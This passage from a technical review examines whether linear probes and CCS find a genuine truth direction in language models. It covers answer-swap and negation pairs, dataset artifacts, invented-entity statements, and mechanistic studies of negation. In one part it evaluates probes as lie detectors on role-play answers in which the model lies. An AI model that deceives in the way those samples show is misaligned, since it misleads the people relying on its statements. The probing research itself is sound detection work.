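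A probe that confidently picks one answer in every pair has zero loss, however many pairs are faulty. So on answer-swap pairs, the loss fits "the better of these two answers" at least as well as it fits "true". Often a task only requires choosing the better answer. In one of Burns and colleagues' prompts for causal reasoning, the model must choose which of two options is more likely to be the cause or effect, and there is a right choice even if neither option is the real cause or effect. The probe can mislead when someone applies it to a single claim, or to a list of options that are all wrong, and takes a high score to mean that a statement is true.

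A faulty pair dilutes the truth signal in CRC-TPC, whereas CCS would penalise that signal. If both answers are false, both hidden states contain −t, so the truth term cancels in the difference. The pair then adds no evidence about truth, but it still adds whatever else distinguishes the two answers.

An entity swap can easily leave both statements in a pair true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built statements that a drug is indicated for a certain disease. Many drugs have several uses, so they drew diseases for the false statements at random and rejected any that shared a word with the diseases listed for that drug. When a city name belonged to more than one country, they counted each of those countries as correct.

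### Labels hidden in the construction

Somebody usually has to know which answer is right to guarantee that each pair contains one right answer. Two of the ten data sets in the 2022 study sort texts into more than two topics, with four in AG News and 14 in DBpedia. According to the appendix, Burns and colleagues reduced these to two options for each text by pairing the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and shuffling the order.

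CCS trains without information about which of the two options is correct, so it is unsupervised in the strict sense. But building the pair already used the labels to narrow the choice to two topics. If DBpedia's 14 topics are equally common, this provides 2.8 of the roughly 3.8 bits needed to identify the right one. Without labels, two topics drawn at random from a list of m include the right one with probability 2/m. Both options would then be wrong for half of the AG News texts and 86% of the DBpedia texts, far above the limit of one in five.

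The other eight data sets already had two options. For some, such as choosing the better ending to a story, the data set's creators had supplied a right and a wrong answer, so people had again ensured in advance that one option was right. The reported accuracies therefore describe a choice between two options known to include the right one. That doesn't make the accuracies wrong, but this problem is easier than the intended use, where nobody can guarantee that one of the options is right.

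The filtered mathematics solutions depend on an answer key in the same way. Filtering is necessary because two independent attempts at a problem are often both correct or both incorrect. If a model solves a problem with probability a, exactly one of the two attempts is correct with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half. At a = 0.9, only 18% of pairs contain exactly one correct solution, while 81% contain two. A perfectly accurate probe would then have an average loss of about 1.6 over all pairs.

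One remedy that needs no labels is to keep only pairs whose final numbers differ, which removes every pair with two correct solutions. If a is the probability that a solution is correct, the share of remaining pairs with two wrong solutions is at most (1 − a)/(1 + a). This is 5% at a = 0.9 but 54% at a = 0.3, and it is below 20% whenever a is above two thirds. The remedy therefore works on problems that the model usually solves, where label-free methods are least needed.

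Another remedy is to return to "Yes" and "No" and ask about each option separately, as in "Is the topic sports? Yes" paired with "Is the topic sports? No". Exactly one member of each pair is true, whatever the topic is. However, with 14 topics only one claim in 14 is true, so normalisation removes much of the truth signal along with the difference between the endings. In the idealised model, the variance of the truth term is proportional to 1 − s̄², which falls from 1 in a balanced set to 0.27. That is still better than the 0.14 from pairing topics at random, where only one pair in seven carries any truth signal.

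### Claims that are neither true nor false

For some claims, neither "Yes" nor "No" is right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes treat statements about things that do not exist. They split real names into overlapping runs of two or three letters, generated new names from the frequencies of those runs, and discarded any that resembled a real name in a database or a web search. This left 219 of the 500 invented city names. One resulting statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". A model cannot have learned whether this is true, so the researchers label it "neither".

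They studied 16 open models released in 2024, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and trained several two-way probes on real true and false statements. They also used conformal prediction to let these probes abstain. This method uses held-out examples to find the typical range of scores for true statements and for false ones. If a score fits neither range, or both, the statement counts as "neither". A probe that tracks truth should abstain on Staakess.

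In most cases the probes did not abstain. The table gives results on statements about cities for a probe that uses the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to that of true ones:

| Model | True statements called true | False statements called false | Invented, called true | Invented, called false | Invented, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 91% | 7% | 66% | 27% |
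| Gemma-2-9B-it | 89% | 93% | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 92% | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 88% | 92% | 38% | 59% | 3% |

The probes are about equally accurate on real cities, but the probe for Gemma-2-9B labels most statements about invented cities "false", while the probe for Gemma-2-9B-it labels most of them "true". Gemma-2-9B-it is the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and the extra training was enough to cause this reversal.

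The figures of 7% and 79% also don't fit an alternative labelling that one might defend, in which a statement that locates a non-existent city is false and its negation is true. A probe that followed this labelling would call 50% of the invented statements true, because half of them contain "not". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each statement and its negation in the same portion of the data. If every statement about an invented city in the test portion is paired with its negation, the 79% figure means that the probe on Gemma-2-9B-it called both statements true in at least 58% of the pairs.

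The probe's classifications also differ from the model's answers to prompts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the models a multiple-choice question that included "neither" as an option. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct labeled 2% of the invented city statements true, 57% false and 37% neither, while the probe on the same model labeled 62% true.

This study did not test CCS, and the two-way probes it did test were trained with labels. CCS has the same two-way output, and its loss also penalizes low confidence in both answers, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Canavan and colleagues included CCS in a related test that mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. With every label-free method they tried, the scores for the political claims were spread nearly as widely as those for the mathematics, as if the political claims had equally definite answers.

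Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. They trained one classifier to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others, and found that the two classifiers' directions were far from opposite. With their preferred method, the directions scored 1.93 on a measure that would be close to 1 if both lay on a single line and 2 if they were fully independent.

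This evidence is weaker than the result on invented names, because "all others" includes the statements that are neither true nor false. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0), and the average invented one at (0, 1), then truth and falsehood are exact opposites. But the direction from the average of the other two groups to the true statements is (1.5, −0.5), and for the false statements it is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, while exact opposites would have −1. Both directions point partly away from the invented statements, which could explain some of the reported asymmetry.

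### Plausibility as a clue

Even when exactly one answer is right, the wrong one often differs from it in ways other than truth, most commonly by being less probable. People write "Paris" and "France" together far more often than "Paris" and "Germany", and a language model learns to predict what people write. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative sentences about cities and Spanish words, truth and the model's log-probability were highly correlated. A direction for "probable continuation" would therefore sort those sentences nearly as well as a direction for truth, and it would satisfy CCS.

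Marks and Tegmark's way of choosing the false countries deals with only part of this. It stops the country's name from being a clue by itself, but the combination of city and country can still be improbable, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China". Choosing a near miss, such as a neighbouring country, would narrow the gap in probability, but for words and drugs a near miss is more likely to be partly correct. Excluding wrong diseases that share a word with a right one reduces accidental truths, but it also makes the false answers less plausible.

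Marks and Tegmark built a data set with no factual content to test whether their probes detected more than plausibility. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell these endings apart responds to probability alone. It accurately classified the Spanish translations, in which the true sentences are also the probable ones. It did worse than chance on some other sets, particularly those where true statements tend to be improbable. The models must therefore represent something about truth in addition to plausibility.

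An intervention experiment complicates this conclusion. Marks and Tegmark showed Llama-2 models a statement about a Spanish word, asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE", and shifted the hidden states along a probe's direction while the model processed the statement. An effect of 0 means that the shift left the model's answers unchanged, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently true as the genuine ones, or the reverse. In each case below, the direction is the difference between two group averages:

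| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction computed from text with no facts in it made the larger model accept false translations more readily than the direction computed from true and false sentences about cities. It was much less effective at making either model reject true translations. The result also depends on the method, because when Marks and Tegmark computed the direction with logistic regression instead of averages, the likely and unlikely endings gave effects of only 0.05 and 0.08 on the smaller model. They list the strength of the plausibility direction as an open question. At the least, plausibility and truth are hard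 to separate in statements made by swapping an entity.

### Style as a clue

A wrong answer can also differ from the right one in length, tone or caution, especially when somebody has written it to be wrong. Researchers found this problem well before contrast pairs, in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a large data set called SNLI, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one new sentence for each of the three relations. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone, without the originals. It predicted the relation correctly about 67% of the time, roughly twice the rate of guessing, partly because workers asked for a contradiction often used words such as "nobody" and "never".

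Multiple-choice questions have similar weaknesses. TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, is a set of questions that each have a popular but false answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) found that a few simple rules about the answer options could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

Clues of this kind are harder to notice than the unrelated by-products discussed earlier. If the length of the answers is unrelated to their truth, a probe that finds length will score near 50%, and the researcher will know that something is wrong. But if the wrong answers are usually shorter, the same probe will score well on both the training pairs and new pairs from the same source, so accuracy alone cannot reveal the mistake. Researchers can detect it by hiding the question and checking whether a classifier still picks the right answer. If it does, it must be using something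 other than the facts the question is about.

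## How well language models handle negation

A negation pair is only useful if the model represents the difference that "not" makes, and early tests suggested that the word often had no effect on models' predictions. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that masked language models, which fill in a missing word, tended to complete both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". Ettinger reported similar results that year. Gubelmann and Handschuh disagreed in 2022. They tested such models on closely matched sentences and found that the models did respond to negation, and that the earlier failures came mainly from how the tests presented it.

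In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models that continue a text and found that the larger ones did worse. They gave prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how much weight the top predictions gave to words that would make the sentence false, such as "painkiller". Among the GPT-Neo models, the smallest made the fewest errors. The error score was 0.083 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Putting the affirmative sentence before the negated one raised the errors sharply, because the models repeated what they had just seen. García-Ferrero and colleagues, whose 400,000 sentences are described above, reached a similar conclusion. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary, models relied on superficial cues, and further training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

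Since then, developers have routinely trained models to follow instructions, which had already improved results on some of the 2023 tests. Truong and colleagues also got strong results from ChatGPT on a few hard examples, and warned that their findings might not hold for newer models. Some of the findings are now out of date, but models still often answer a negated question as if "not" were missing.

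### Asking for any answer but the right one

Yoon and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", with each question in its own prompt. The pairs came from six benchmarks. Two cover general facts, two cover invented worlds described in supplied documents, and two ask about images. One of the factual benchmarks uses unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", instead of questions.

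They scored each pair in three stages. A pair counted only if the model answered the original question correctly. They then checked whether the answer to the negated question differed in meaning from the original answer, and if it did, whether it was still the right kind of thing, such as a city. The last two columns below give the results of these two checks, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Original questions correct | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
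|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |

In 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, the models repeated an answer they had just given correctly. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always suitable. Larger models no longer do worse in this test, at least within the Gemma 3 family, where the largest model changed its answer most often.

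Comparisons between model families are less reliable because each model is tested only on the negated versions of questions it got right, so a stronger model gets a different and probably harder set. Llama and OLMo also can't process images, so their averages cover four benchmarks instead of six. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna averages 42.4%, below the average for the much smaller OLMo.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. Its judgements matched the majority judgement of three human annotators in 96% of decisions, but the annotators checked only answers from Gemma 3 12B.

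When a prompt was negated, the six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had given it a higher probability, although the strength and shape of this relationship varied from model to model. This may seem surprising, since a model that is sure Madrid is the capital of Spain has the best basis for ruling it out when asked what the capital is not.

Models also favour certain answers to negated questions. If a model often says "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country, it will be right for Spain and wrong for France. Gemma 3 12B changed its original answer under negation in 53.2% of cases when that answer differed from its most frequent answer to negated questions, and in 34.2% when the two were the same. The gap had the same direction in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of it may be circular, because repeating an original answer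 under negation can itself make that answer the most frequent one.

### Naming an alternative and judging a claim

People rarely have a reason to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", since almost any city is a correct answer, so a reader might reasonably take "not" for a mistake. The checks on the benchmark did not screen out such questions, because Yoon and colleagues instructed the model doing the checking to judge grammar and accept wording that would be unusual in conversation. The link with confidence also fits this explanation, since "not" looks more like a mistake when the answer to the question without it is more obvious.

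But the question form cannot fully explain this, because all eight models changed their answers less often on the unfinished sentences than on PopQA, the other factual benchmark. In Marks and Tegmark's data, France was also the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". However, such unfinished sentences are unusual too, and they also require the model to supply an alternative.

Contrast pairs do not require that. To classify "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", a model has to connect Madrid with Spain and reverse the verdict, without finding another city or giving it a higher probability than Madrid. The results of 2023 show that the two abilities can come apart. Truong and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT was slightly worse at completing negated sentences, with an error score of 0.195 against 0.172. But it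 was much better at deciding whether one sentence followed from another when either contained an added "not":

| Task | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI with added negation (three options) | 26.7% | 64.0% |
| MNLI with added negation (three options) | 35.9% | 54.8% |
| RTE with added negation (two options) | 52.5% | 76.7% |

Truong and colleagues point out that InstructGPT may have been trained on similar tasks. It also did no better than guessing on another set, which tests whether a model can tell if not owning a dog implies not owning a mammal. Even so, a model's score for naming alternatives is a poor measure of how well it judges negated claims.

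For current models, the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues comes closer to testing whether they can judge truth, though its questions concern inferences about probability rather than facts. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71.0% on "Is it true that …?" questions and 58.4% on "Is it false that …?" questions. Part of this drop comes from the answer key. Given that Savir might be at the party, the key counts "Savir will probably be there" as false. But the premise leaves this open, so "No" is a defensible answer to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?".

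Questions about valid inferences avoid this problem. For example, if Savir must be at the party, the claim that he will probably be there is plainly not false. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.2% without negation and 76.2% with it, and Gemma 4 31B scored 97.7% and 76.1%. One fifth of the negated questions began "Does it not follow that …?", which often sounds like an invitation to agree. If both models got all of those wrong, they got 95% of the rest right.

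That would be far better than the results for naming alternatives, but it doesn't show that the models understood the negation. The correct answer to every negated question about a valid inference is "No", so a model could score highly by saying "No" whenever a question contained a word such as "false" or "incorrect". Opus 4.7 answered "Yes" to only 10% of the questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid", although "Yes" was correct for about 27% of them according to the answer key.

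Many models favor one answer even when the questions contain no negation. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions whose answer was "Yes" and on those whose answer was "No", and leaving out the negated questions raised the number only to ten. A model that misjudges a negated claim may therefore have a general preference for one answer. Burns and colleagues calibrated their zero-shot baseline because of the same problem.

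These results don't settle how reliably current models judge plain negated facts. They are also weak evidence about models that reason step by step, which could first write that Madrid is the capital and then rule it out. Hasan and colleagues turned such reasoning off where they could, and Yoon and colleagues don't report which setting they used for the two closed models.

### How "not" changes the answer

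Yoon and colleagues also traced how a model handles negation when it succeeds. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. To find out which parts matter, the researchers ran the model on the original and the negated question, copied part of the computation from one run into the other, and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed. A score of 0% means the copying had no effect, and 100% means the preference moved all the way to its value in the other run.

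In Gemma 3 12B, information about "not" reaches the last token of the prompt mainly through other words. In layers 8 to 11, it moves to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and copying this path has an effect of 15.1%. In layers 22 to 25, it moves from these and other words to the last token, with effects of 21.9%. The direct path from "not" to the last token has an effect of only 1.3%.

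Once information about the negation reaches the last token, it moves that token's hidden state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the hidden state for each original question from the hidden state for its negated version, then compared these differences with their mean. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity to the mean was 0.853. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero.

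This shared shift affects the answer. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted it from the hidden state of a negated question, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The effect was much weaker in some other models:

| Model | Layer | Original answer, no change made | Original answer, shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
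| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The choice of layer explains some of this variation. In a separate experiment on the two factual benchmarks, subtracting the shift at layer 14 of Llama moved the model's preference 21% of the way back to the original answer. The result for Gemma is still the clearest, and a single direction may not control negation equally in every model.

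After the shift, three changes lead to a new answer. Some attention heads that would have retrieved "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain". Other heads pay more attention to words such as "the capital of", so the model still tends to answer with a city. Certain MLP neurons then favour particular cities, such as Paris. Yoon and colleagues tested how much the heads and neurons contributed by restoring selected ones to their values from the original question. Restoring five heads moved the preference 21.4% of the way back, against 2.1% for randomly chosen heads. Restoring 256 neurons moved it 24.7%, against 0.1% for random ones.

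An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that these neurons work mainly by suppressing the original answer, although they describe the neurons as promoting an alternative. Doubling the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons reduced the probability of the original answer by a factor of nearly 4,000 on average. The probability of the alternative also fell, but only by a factor of about three, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original answer.

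The neurons also do not seem to adjust to the particular answer the model must avoid. Within a category such as cities, negation pushed the model's preferences in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, towards the answer the model gave most often under negation. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human reading in which people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude.

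When a model repeats its original answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one of the heads, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. Doubling the change in the neurons corrected some of these failures. In 606 cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated the original answer, it then did so only 58.6% of the time.

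Yoon and colleagues infer that a strongly supported answer can survive a correction that is too weak. Confident answers are harder to overturn, which fits this account, but a more direct test did not confirm it. In Gemma 3 4B, the paths that retrieve the original answer gave it less support in the failures than in the successes, and in the three other models there was no clear difference. The reason for the link with confidence remains uncertain.

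### Working negation and late shortcuts

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside a different set of models and attributed the failures to a competing process. They paired prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with affirmative versions that replaced "not" with "indeed" to keep the number of words the same. For each pair, they compared the scores of two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog". They tested 648 pairs on six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and had about 7 billion parameters each.

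This setup can measure both accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer scores higher. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong answer stays ahead. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model has responded correctly to the negation but still answers "frog".

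| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

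Accuracy on negated prompts was close to 50%, but the sensitivity figures show that the model was not guessing, because "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. Something else in the model evidently pushed the scores back towards "frog".

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards by letting them attend only to the current token and the first one. This raised accuracy in every model (last column), and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that heads in these later layers promote words that often occur with "amphibian", regardless of "not". The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, since each is the best result over all starting layers. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so these heads do not account for every failure.

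Intermediate versions of OLMo 2 suggest when the shortcut develops. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell early in training and then partly recovered, while its sensitivity was already present early on.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might process "not Y". It could suppress words related to Y, or it could construct a representation of the opposite, for instance by turning "not gas" into something close to "solid". To distinguish these, they translated the output of the middle attention layers into words. With "not located near the ocean", the output promoted "inland", and with "not in Asia" it promoted "America". A language model then labelled the words. By its labels, the most strongly promoted words included at least one related to "not Y" in over 80% of examples, and the most strongly suppressed words included words related to Y in over 30%. Zhou and colleagues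 conclude that models do both, and that construction contributes more.

The test behind this comparison is generous because it uses the ten most promoted words from each of nine layers, giving each example up to 90 chances to produce a match. Suppression may also be harder to detect with this method. When Zhou and colleagues examined components in later layers the same way, the promoted words were often related to the topic, but the suppressed words mostly made no sense. The percentages therefore measure how often the method detected each process, not how much each contributed to the answer.

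### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that "not" first affects the words near it, and that its effect reaches the end of the prompt only in the middle layers. Both also find that suppression and promotion work together, and that negation processing remains active when the model gives the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues think construction matters more and attribute failures to separate shortcut heads, while Yoon and colleagues think suppression matters more and attribute failures to a correction that is too weak or that favours the answer it should exclude.

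The choice of prompts probably explains much of the first disagreement. "Not a gas" suggests a liquid or a solid, so the model can construct an opposite. But "not the capital of Spain" rules out one city without giving any reason to prefer another, so the model can do little except suppress Madrid and default to another city it often produces.

The two explanations of failure may also overlap. When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the head that Yoon and colleagues examined still gave 17.2% of its attention to words such as "Spain". One could describe this as incomplete suppression or as the head still promoting the original answer. Disabling late attention, as Zhou and colleagues did, would stop such a head in either case. The studies also used different models, and the closest match is between the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

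### Consequences for negation pairs

Language models can be sensitive to negation without answering negated prompts accurately, which is encouraging for anyone building probes. A model that completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog" may still have processed the negation in its middle layers. Poor answers to negated prompts therefore don't show that the hidden states lack the negated meaning.

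However, it is easy to detect "not" without finding how it changes a claim's meaning. Zhou and colleagues could tell prompts with and without "not" apart almost perfectly by layer 4, using only two principal components of the hidden state at the end of the negated phrase. This shows that the hidden state records the presence of "not", but a probe for truth also needs the result of applying "not" to the claim.

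A small calculation shows why a record of the word is insufficient. Let a be 1 if the claim without "not" is true and −1 if it is false, and let n be 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". The sentence as a whole is true when a and n are equal. Suppose that the hidden state contains a and n only as separate terms, so that a linear probe gives the score

αa + βn + b

Four sentences cover all the cases:

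| Sentence | a | n | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | 1 | 1 | Yes | α + β + b |
| Madrid is not the capital of France | −1 | −1 | Yes | −α − β + b |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | 1 | −1 | No | α − β + b |
| Madrid is the capital of France | −1 | 1 | No | −α + β + b |

The two true sentences have an average score of b, and so do the two false ones, so no choice of α, β and b can place both true sentences above both false ones. A linear probe can succeed on all four only if the model has already combined the claim with its negation and represents the result separately. Zhou and colleagues found constructed meanings, which suggests that models combine "not" with what follows it. But turning "not near the ocean" into "inland" is a different operation from working out that a complete sentence is false.

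The shared shift causes a second difficulty. An average cosine similarity of 0.853 implies that a single direction accounts for, on average, at least 73% (0.853²) of the squared length of the change from a question to its negated version. This direction can't represent truth, because neither "What is the capital of Spain?" nor "What is not the capital of Spain?" is true or false. If statements behave similarly, the largest difference between the members of a negation pair will simply reflect that one contains "not". These figures come from questions that one model handled successfully, so the share for statements could well be different.

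Normalisation removes only the average shift. Negation pushed Gemma's preferences towards one particular city and one particular sport, so a difference between the topics would remain after normalising a set that mixes them.

The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, the presence of "not" is readable from layer 4 onward, but the attention layers that carry its combined meaning to the end of the prompt are around layer 14, and the shortcut heads are around layer 17. A probe on an early layer could therefore separate the two members of every pair before the model has computed the negated one's meaning.

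## Which truth direction each kind of pair isolates

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and most did worse than guessing on negated sentences. A probe that recognises truth in affirmative sentences should also work on sentences that contain "not".

They trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on labelled affirmative sentences. For the test on scientific facts, the training sentences were about animals, capitals, cities, companies, elements and inventions. For the test on companies, facts replaced companies in the training data. They then tried each probe on affirmative and negated sentences about the topic they had held out:

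| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so chance is about 50%, and five of the six results on them are below it. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would score roughly 18% on the negated facts. The actual scores are between that and chance, so "not" affected the probes' outputs somewhat, but too little.

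Levinstein and Herrmann then retrained the probes on all the affirmative sentences, including the originals of the test sentences, and on negated sentences about the other topic. Accuracy on negated sentences rose, but only to between 52.6% and 62.9%. But for the test on facts, the training data contained 550 negated sentences and about 16,000 affirmative ones. A probe could fit this data well while getting most of the negated sentences wrong.

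CCS did no better on the same model. Levinstein and Herrmann paired sentences about facts and companies with their negations, and the probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not". They had normalised the hidden states, but that prevents this solution only for a linear probe. The probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could separate two groups with the same average if their distributions had different shapes. In layer 52, the outputs followed negation less closely, but accuracy was still 50.2%.

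### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the supervised probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. Marks and Tegmark suggested a candidate, which they called "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, and a model may represent this whether the sentence contains "is in" or "is not in". Close association therefore correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish it from truth.

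Bürger and colleagues expressed a similar idea as a formula. They approximate the hidden state h of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state of all statements with the same topic and polarity. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G, the general truth direction, points from false to true in both polarities. The vector t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction, points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones.

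The product τp is 1 whenever the claim without "not" is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so its product is (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". t_P therefore encodes the truth of the claim without "not", while t_G encodes the truth of the whole sentence, which the model can represent only after combining the claim with the negation.

Within affirmative statements, t_G and t_P combine into a single direction, t_A = t_G + t_P, and within negated statements they give t_N = t_G − t_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which examines small language models, takes each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and measures t_A and t_N as differences between group averages. It then obtains t_G from their sum and t_P from their difference.

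For a single topic, the formula can always fit the four averages exactly, one for each combination of truth and polarity, because it has four vectors to fit them with (two values of μ, t_G and t_P). The formula is testable only because it uses the same t_G and t_P for every topic.

Bürger and colleagues tested this claim on six topics, mainly with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, using the hidden state of the last token at layer 12. They estimated both directions by least squares from five topics and measured how well each separated true from false statements on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

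They also averaged the hidden states of the true statements and of the false statements separately in each set, then applied PCA to the averages. Two components explained more than 60% of the variance, and these matched t_G and t_P with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements in German, produced no important third component. The pattern also appeared in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B.

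The two components still leave up to 40% of the variance in the averages unexplained, and they explain only about 10% of the variance in the raw hidden states. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, they could still find a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some features therefore track truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on pairs from a single topic may find one of those.

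Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD from t_G, with a threshold that depends on polarity. They compared it with other methods on topics absent from the training data, and on 104 role-play answers by the model, such as an estate agent's reply about termites, which the first author had sorted into lies and truthful replies:

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play answers |
|---|---|---|
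| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |
| Difference of averages | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| CCS on negation pairs | 84.8% ± 6.4 | 73% ± 12 |

The first three methods used labels. CCS did far better here than on LLaMA-30B, but its results varied widely between training runs.

A direction that ranks statements correctly can still misclassify them if the threshold is wrong. TTPD made roughly 200 errors on statements about cities, all of them false statements classified as true, although t_G separated the true and false statements in that set perfectly. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar gap between ranking and classification. Its t_G, fitted on Qwen3-32B, had an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity. On 200 held-out statements, scored in 15 models, the median AUROC was 0.96, but a threshold that classified 1% of the false statements as true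 typically identified only half of the true ones.

### What follows for each kind of pair

The formula implies which truth direction each kind of pair should isolate. The results below are deduced from it rather than measured, so they hold only as far as the formula does.

Take a negation pair whose affirmative member has truth value τ. The negated member has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so the product τp is the same for both. Writing μ_A and μ_N for the averages of the affirmative and negated statements, the two hidden states and their difference are

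affirmative: μ_A + τ·t_G + τ·t_P

negated: μ_N − τ·t_G + τ·t_P

difference: (μ_A − μ_N) + 2τ·t_G

In a negation pair, the t_P term cancels because both statements contain the same bare claim. Normalisation removes μ_A − μ_N, at least if the set covers one topic. When true and false claims are balanced, this leaves 2τ·t_G, so the pair isolates the general direction, t_G.

In an answer-swap pair made of affirmative sentences, such as "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Peru", polarity stays the same and only truth changes. Leaving aside whatever else distinguishes the two answers, the difference is

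2τ·(t_G + t_P)

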